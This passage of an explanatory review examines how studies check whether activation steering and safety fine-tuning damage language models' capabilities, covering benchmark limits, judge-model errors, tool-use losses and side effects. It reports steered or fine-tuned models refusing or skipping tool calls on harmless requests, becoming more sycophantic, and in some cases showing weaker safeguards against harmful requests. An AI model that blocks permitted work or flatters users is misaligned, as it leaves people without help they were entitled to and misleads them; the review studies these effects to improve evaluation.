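Toxicity classifiers have a similar problem. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the toxicity score began to rise at about the strength where the text began to degrade, because the classifier scores a loop of toxic words as toxic. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the vector had started to work. The topic score, by contrast, rose up to a strength of 2, then fell at 5 as the text degraded.

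Judge models do not necessarily solve this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues wanted to measure whether a text expressed a concept, not how well it was written, so they told a judge model to count any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. But the judge also counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil, which produced a false early peak in the results. Adding counterexamples and an instruction to reject gibberish removed much of this peak. Under the revised instructions, the judge still accepted repetitive text if its main meaning was malice, so the new score did not measure quality either.

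In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of a steering method. When they read the outputs, they found that the two versions with the highest automatic scores often produced degenerate text.

Such errors can lead researchers to choose a strength that breaks the model if they pick the one with the highest behaviour score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength at which the model shows no clear degeneration, then choosing the best strength below it that keeps the increase in cross-entropy within a set limit. Because cross-entropy on human text can miss loops, the first step should include generating longer replies with the steered model and counting those that repeat themselves or fail to stop.

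## If a model passes these benchmarks, has its capability been preserved?

A model that passes MMLU, HellaSwag and similar tests has probably kept most of the abilities they measure, but it may have lost others. Raj tested this by choosing steering strengths that kept benchmark scores within a fixed limit, then giving the steered models different tasks. On average, the models became worse at written arithmetic and at predicting ordinary text.

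### Choosing a strength within a limit

Raj applied CAA to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The experiment covered the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied, including sycophancy and refusal. For each model and behaviour, Raj first found the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, without looking at capability.

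At that layer, Raj tried four strengths in each direction, from 0.5 to 2. Each steered model answered 1,500 MMLU questions, 1,500 HellaSwag questions and 1,418 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. For each benchmark k, a program compared the answers with the baseline question by question and calculated L, the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength α was allowed if

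min L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where the minimum is over the three benchmarks and ε is the limit: 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Because the rule uses the minimum, a gain on one benchmark cannot make up for a loss on another. Raj then chose the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no other strength was allowed.

Suppose the limit is 3 points. At a strength of 1, the behaviour changes by 10 points and the three lower bounds are −1.2, −0.9 and −2.1. At 1.5, the behaviour changes by 14 points, but the HellaSwag bound is −3.4, which is beyond the limit, so the strength to use under the rule is 1.

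Finally, Raj froze each setting and retested it on new questions about the behaviour and roughly 4,200 new benchmark questions. A setting passed if its effect on the behaviour was still statistically significant and all three benchmarks again stayed within the limit. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 combinations at each limit.

| Limit | Nonzero settings | Survived the retest | Share |
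|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across all nonzero settings, steering changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 points in the first test and 12.4 in the retest. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 passed the capability retest.

Much of this failure may be noise. The lower bound is at least 1.645 standard errors below the measured change. With 1,500 MMLU questions and a flip rate of 14%, that margin is 1.6 points, so even a harmless setting would have to score 0.6 points above the baseline to pass a 1-point limit, which would happen about 27% of the time. At a flip rate of 5%, it would pass about half the time, and it would still have to pass the other two benchmarks. With a 3-point limit and a 14% flip rate, the chance of passing on MMLU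 rises to 93%.

Raj also warns that failures at the 1-point limit may reflect uncertainty rather than damage. Results for individual models support this. Mistral did best at the 1-point limit, where 4 of its 5 settings survived, and worst at the 3-point limit, where 8 of 14 did.

The benchmark that came closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models, so using a single benchmark would have allowed some settings that the full set excluded.

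### Losses on tasks outside the limit

Raj then tested the settings chosen at the 3-point limit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the limit for the other benchmarks.

The size of this loss is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions. One answer changes the score by 1.6 points, and at a flip rate of 30% the 95% interval for a single setting is about ±13 points. Only 14 of the 56 individual confidence intervals indicated a loss, and the other 42 included zero. But if steering had no effect on mathematics, only one or two of the 56 should have indicated a loss by chance. Losses also tended to grow with relative strength, which would be unlikely if they were only noise.

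The average also includes 11 settings that failed the capability retest, so it overstates the evidence against settings that passed twice. Those 11 are unlikely to explain the whole result, because even if each had lost 30 points on GSM8K, the remaining settings would have lost more than 5 points on average.

The other additional test used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Raj measured how well each model predicted 32,768 tokens. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, which means the steered models gave the actual next token about 6% less probability. This rise tracked relative strength more closely than the GSM8K loss did, with a rank correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.57 (1 would be a perfect match in ordering).

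Some steered models also failed to finish their replies. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and allowed up to 4,096 tokens on a second attempt. Even then, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 replies when steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. When Raj chose these two settings, both kept MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores within the 3-point limit. Safety researchers would normally avoid steering in these directions, and no replies ran on like this with steering in the opposite directions.

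### Are the effects specific to the steering vector?

Any large disturbance might change how a model answers questions about sycophancy or refusal. Raj therefore compared each of the 109 distinct nonzero settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 vectors of each kind.

| Control vector | What it has in common with the CAA vector | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Length | Any push of this size changes the behaviour |
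| Label-shuffled | Length, examples and method of calculation | The topic or format of the examples changes the behaviour |
| Disruption-matched | Amount of change on unrelated prompts | General disruption changes the behaviour |

To make a label-shuffled vector, Raj swapped the two answers in about half of the example pairs, chosen at random, before averaging the differences. For the disruption-matched vectors, the measure of disruption was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities before and after steering:

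D = Σ p₀(z) log(p₀(z)/p₁(z))

Here p₀(z) is the probability of token z without steering and p₁(z) is its probability with steering. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Raj adjusted the strength of each random vector until its average D on 48 prompts about other behaviours was within 10% of the value for the CAA vector.

The CAA vectors changed the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while each kind of control vector changed it by less than half a point. Size, example format and general disruption are therefore poor explanations for the average effect. However, individual shuffled vectors sometimes had substantial effects, and CAA clearly exceeded them in only 72.5% of settings. This may be because a random shuffle rarely cancels the behaviour completely, and rescaling the vector to its full length magnifies what remains.

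Raj compared the controls only on the target behaviour, so they do not explain the GSM8K losses. Running GSM8K with the disruption-matched vectors would help explain them. If those vectors caused equal losses, the damage would probably come from disturbing the model in general, and researchers could reduce it only by disturbing the model less. If they caused smaller losses, the behaviour's direction would probably overlap with something the model needs for mathematics.

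### Reasoning in several steps

Letter scoring on MMLU can't measure how small errors accumulate when each step of a written solution depends on the ones before. If steering lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, the chance of getting all eight steps of a solution right falls from 92% to 78%.

Not every steering method reduces GSM8K scores. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods on four models, aiming to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They used 500 questions per benchmark. GSM8K accuracy changed by between −4 and +7 points, except with one method on one model. Five of the 20 comparisons provide no information because Gemma 2B scored zero before steering, mainly for not following the required answer format.

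*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a chosen direction, to keep models close to their usual assistant character. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60% without an overall loss on the capability tests, which included 1,000 GSM8K problems and 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers chose the setting partly for its scores on these tests, so the result might be less favourable on new questions. They also added up the changes across benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another.

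This result may differ from Raj's partly because the researchers chose the steering strength differently. Raj looked for the largest behavioural effect within the limit, which favours strong steering. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and this need not be the strongest.

### Open-ended writing

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering in ordinary use has to work over a whole response. A multiple-choice test checks only one answer token, so it can miss losses that appear in long answers, such as the invented facts that Braun and colleagues found in steered summaries.

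Open-ended tests can also show that steering does not have its intended effect. In Raj's test, a judge model rated each behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, falling from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and rising to 2.77 with it added. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice results might subtract the hallucination vector and get a model that hallucinates slightly more. Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ones, so small differences should be treated with caution.

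A capability control on each steering vector separately is also weak evidence that the vectors are safe to combine. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that both coherence and the effect on each trait declined as researchers steered towards more traits at once. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them worked best, but the strength could need adjusting whenever the number of traits changed.

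### Tool use and long tasks

MMLU, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA do not test tool use, though many language models now work as agents that act through tools as well as writing text. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as a function name with the details of a bank transfer, and a program carries it out.

A model can lose much of its usefulness as an agent by failing to act. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful and harmless requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They steered the models towards refusal, increasing the steering strength as long as the output stayed coherent. In Qwen3 14B, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe tool call fell from 54% to 24%, but the share of harmless requests that led to any tool call also fell, from 66% to 48%.

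The losses were greater in three other models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, the steering strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of tool calls on harmless requests. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest steering strength that kept the output coherent reduced unsafe calls from 12% to 4% and removed 82% of calls on harmless requests. When the steered models still made a reasonable number of calls on harmful requests, more than half of those calls were unsafe. Steering mainly made the models less likely to call tools at all, so the fall in unsafe calls overstates the gain in safety.

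Weaker steering sometimes worked better. In Mistral 7B, it reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues did not compare these results with MMLU scores, so their study does not show that a model could pass MMLU with losses this large. It does show that a model that writes coherent text may still fail to use tools properly.

Even steering towards more tool use can reduce it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tried to make a model use tools more. Without steering, the model made no tool calls in 38% of the test scenarios. This share rose to 58% at a steering strength of 2 and fell to 26% at 3. Testing only one strength would have given a misleading picture of the others.

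Fine-tuning provides the most extreme example. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on AgentAlign, a collection of about 18,700 examples in which a model refuses harmful agent tasks and completes harmless ones. The model's safety rate on their own benchmark rose from 44% to 91%. But its score fell from 64% to 17% on BFCL Multi-Turn, where a model must complete a series of actions that leave a simulated system in the right state. It also fell from 86% to 65% on API-Bank, a test of tool calls in areas such as scheduling and banking.

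The AgentAlign paper had reported only a minimal loss of usefulness, measured on the harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a safety benchmark. Sun and colleagues consider those tasks easier and less realistic. The two results come from separate experiments, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. But a fall of 47 points on 200 tasks is far too large to be noise, and it shows how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of control.

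Tool use can survive steering when researchers include it in the control. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) allowed only steering strengths that lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary tool-use tasks by at most five points. On 914 new tasks, the final changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.84 points to a gain of 1.20. In Llama 3.1 70B, steering reduced harmful tool calls by 35 points, although the estimate ranged from 12 to 39 depending on which judge model labelled the responses.

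Long tasks are expensive to run, so tests of them are often small. *LPS-Bench* (2026) measured whether a safety instruction in the prompt made four models less useful for harmless computer tasks. Across 56 tasks, the changes in success rate ranged from −8.9 points (five tasks lost) to +3.6 points (two gained). A test this small can rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

### Changes in other behaviours

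A model can keep all its abilities and still behave differently in unintended ways. Goyal and Daumé use "specificity" to mean the extent to which an intervention changes only what it is meant to change, and they divide it into three kinds. In an experiment that shows how these differ, they steered models to rely on a passage from the user when it contradicts what the model remembers. For example, a model may remember that Arkansas won the 1994 US college basketball championship, while the passage says that Duke won.

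| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Test in this example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K |
| Control | Closely related behaviour in normal conditions | With no passage, the model still answers Arkansas |
| Robustness | The same behaviour in difficult conditions | Given a passage about the 1996 champions, Kentucky, the model still answers Arkansas for 1994 |

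Steering made the models follow the supplied passage more often, while their fluency, benchmark scores and answers from memory largely held up. But the steered models were less robust, as they were more likely to take an answer, such as Kentucky in the example, from an irrelevant passage. MMLU could not detect this because its questions don't include misleading passages. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight included a test of general specificity and none tested robustness.

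Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked at a wider range of behaviours. They steered three models with five methods, aiming to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. To summarise the side effects, they use a quantity they call entanglement:

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The sum covers the n datasets that do not measure the intended behaviour. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10.

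Entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning, measured with ARC-Challenge and GPQA. It was highest for moral and political judgment and for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation. Some social behaviours worsened by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. A researcher who ran only the two reasoning benchmarks would have noticed almost none of this. Both are multiple-choice tests, so the stable scores are weak evidence about longer written reasoning.

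These side effects occurred even though Siu and colleagues had filtered out vectors that greatly changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. Without the filter, entanglement more than doubled in many cases. Steering only when a prompt seemed relevant reduced entanglement, except when the target was bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for the method to distinguish them.

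Some of the steered models in these two studies had weaker safeguards against harmful requests even though their general benchmark scores had barely changed.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures how common such changes are in the most detail. For each of three models, the researchers steered about 50 behaviours one at a time, at strengths that did not cause degeneration, and had a judge model rate all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects are unlikely to come from simply disturbing the model.

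About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which many vectors made answers either longer and more explanatory or more concise. A longer explanation is not necessarily worse, so the number of side effects overstates the number of problems. But steering one of the models towards thoroughness changed how readily it admitted uncertainty, which could matter a great deal.

Measuring every pair took about 128,000 steered answers per model, too many for a routine check. The researchers therefore developed a cheaper forecast that uses only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers:

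predicted effect = (Wv) · r

The vector v is the steering vector, and the matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. The vector r is a probe that uses the activations at that later layer to estimate how strongly the model is showing another behaviour. A positive result predicts that steering will strengthen that behaviour.

Among the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at identifying which side effects would be largest. The method could help researchers decide which behaviours to test, but they would still need to measure the side effects.

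### What the standard benchmarks do well

The standard benchmarks take little enough compute to run at every strength. Raj tested 224 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, which required about a million benchmark answers before the retest. If the models had written out each answer in about 200 tokens, they would have generated about 200 million tokens.

Benchmarks that take little compute also catch severe damage. In one of Goyal and Daumé's experiments, a method that learned its vector from examples of the desired answers reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%, which is close to chance. That drop alone would have been enough to reject this setting. GSM8K accuracy also fell from 19% to 2%, and the model's text became much less fluent.

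MMLU may also have detected smaller losses in the same study. Three of the other changes were drops of 7 or 8 points, which the researchers describe as not significant. With 500 questions, a paired comparison has a 95% interval of only about ±5 points, even at a flip rate of 30%. Those drops are probably real, so the evidence that steering preserved general ability is weaker than the researchers suggest.

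Harder or more realistic tests are not always more sensitive either. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty with StTP, scores fell on MMLU, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates multi-turn conversations, and the drop was clearest on MMLU.

Finally, familiar benchmarks make studies easier to compare. If the studies used the same model and scoring method, a reader can see that one intervention lowered the MMLU score by 1 point and another by 14. A new test designed for one intervention might detect more relevant damage, but there would be no earlier results to compare it with.

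### Which tests to add

Recent studies add other tests to cover some of the gaps. The table compares four of them.

| Test | What it adds | How it is scored | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Written reasoning in several steps | A program checks the final number | Slow to generate; a change in answer format can look like a loss |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as a required format or length | A program checks each instruction | Requires generated text; a poor answer can pass if it follows the instructions |
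| MT-Bench | Conversations of more than one turn | A judge model gives a score from 1 to 10 | Only 80 questions; needs a judge, which may be biased or inconsistent |
| Perplexity | Small disturbances in predicting ordinary text | Average log-probability of the tokens | Cheap, but it does not test the model's own writing |

Testing on GSM8K is the most direct way to address Raj's findings, if the sample is large enough. At a flip rate of 30%, the 95% interval is ±13 points with 64 questions and about ±3.4 points with 1,000.

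IFEval can catch a steered model that may know the right answer but ignores a request to give it in three bullet points, and a program can detect this without a judge. *The Assistant Axis* used 541 IFEval problems, enough for an interval of about ±3 points at a flip rate of 14%. It also used 171 questions from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, which is relevant when an intervention changes a model's character.

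MT-Bench is closer to ordinary use, but it has too few questions to detect small changes reliably. If the changes in individual question scores under steering have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the average change is about ±0.4 points on the ten-point scale. A modest loss of quality could easily fall within that range.

Perplexity can be measured precisely with little compute, because one forward pass gives a probability for every token in a passage. In Raj's experiment it was closely related to relative strength, which makes it a good early warning that steering is disturbing the model, though it doesn't show which ability has suffered.

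None of these four tests covers tool use, so agents need a further control such as BFCL. But if an intervention must pass every test, each added test makes it more likely that a harmless intervention will be rejected. If a harmless intervention has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it would pass all of three tests 51% of the time and all of seven tests only 21% of the time. Researchers who add controls therefore need more questions in each one, or wider limits.
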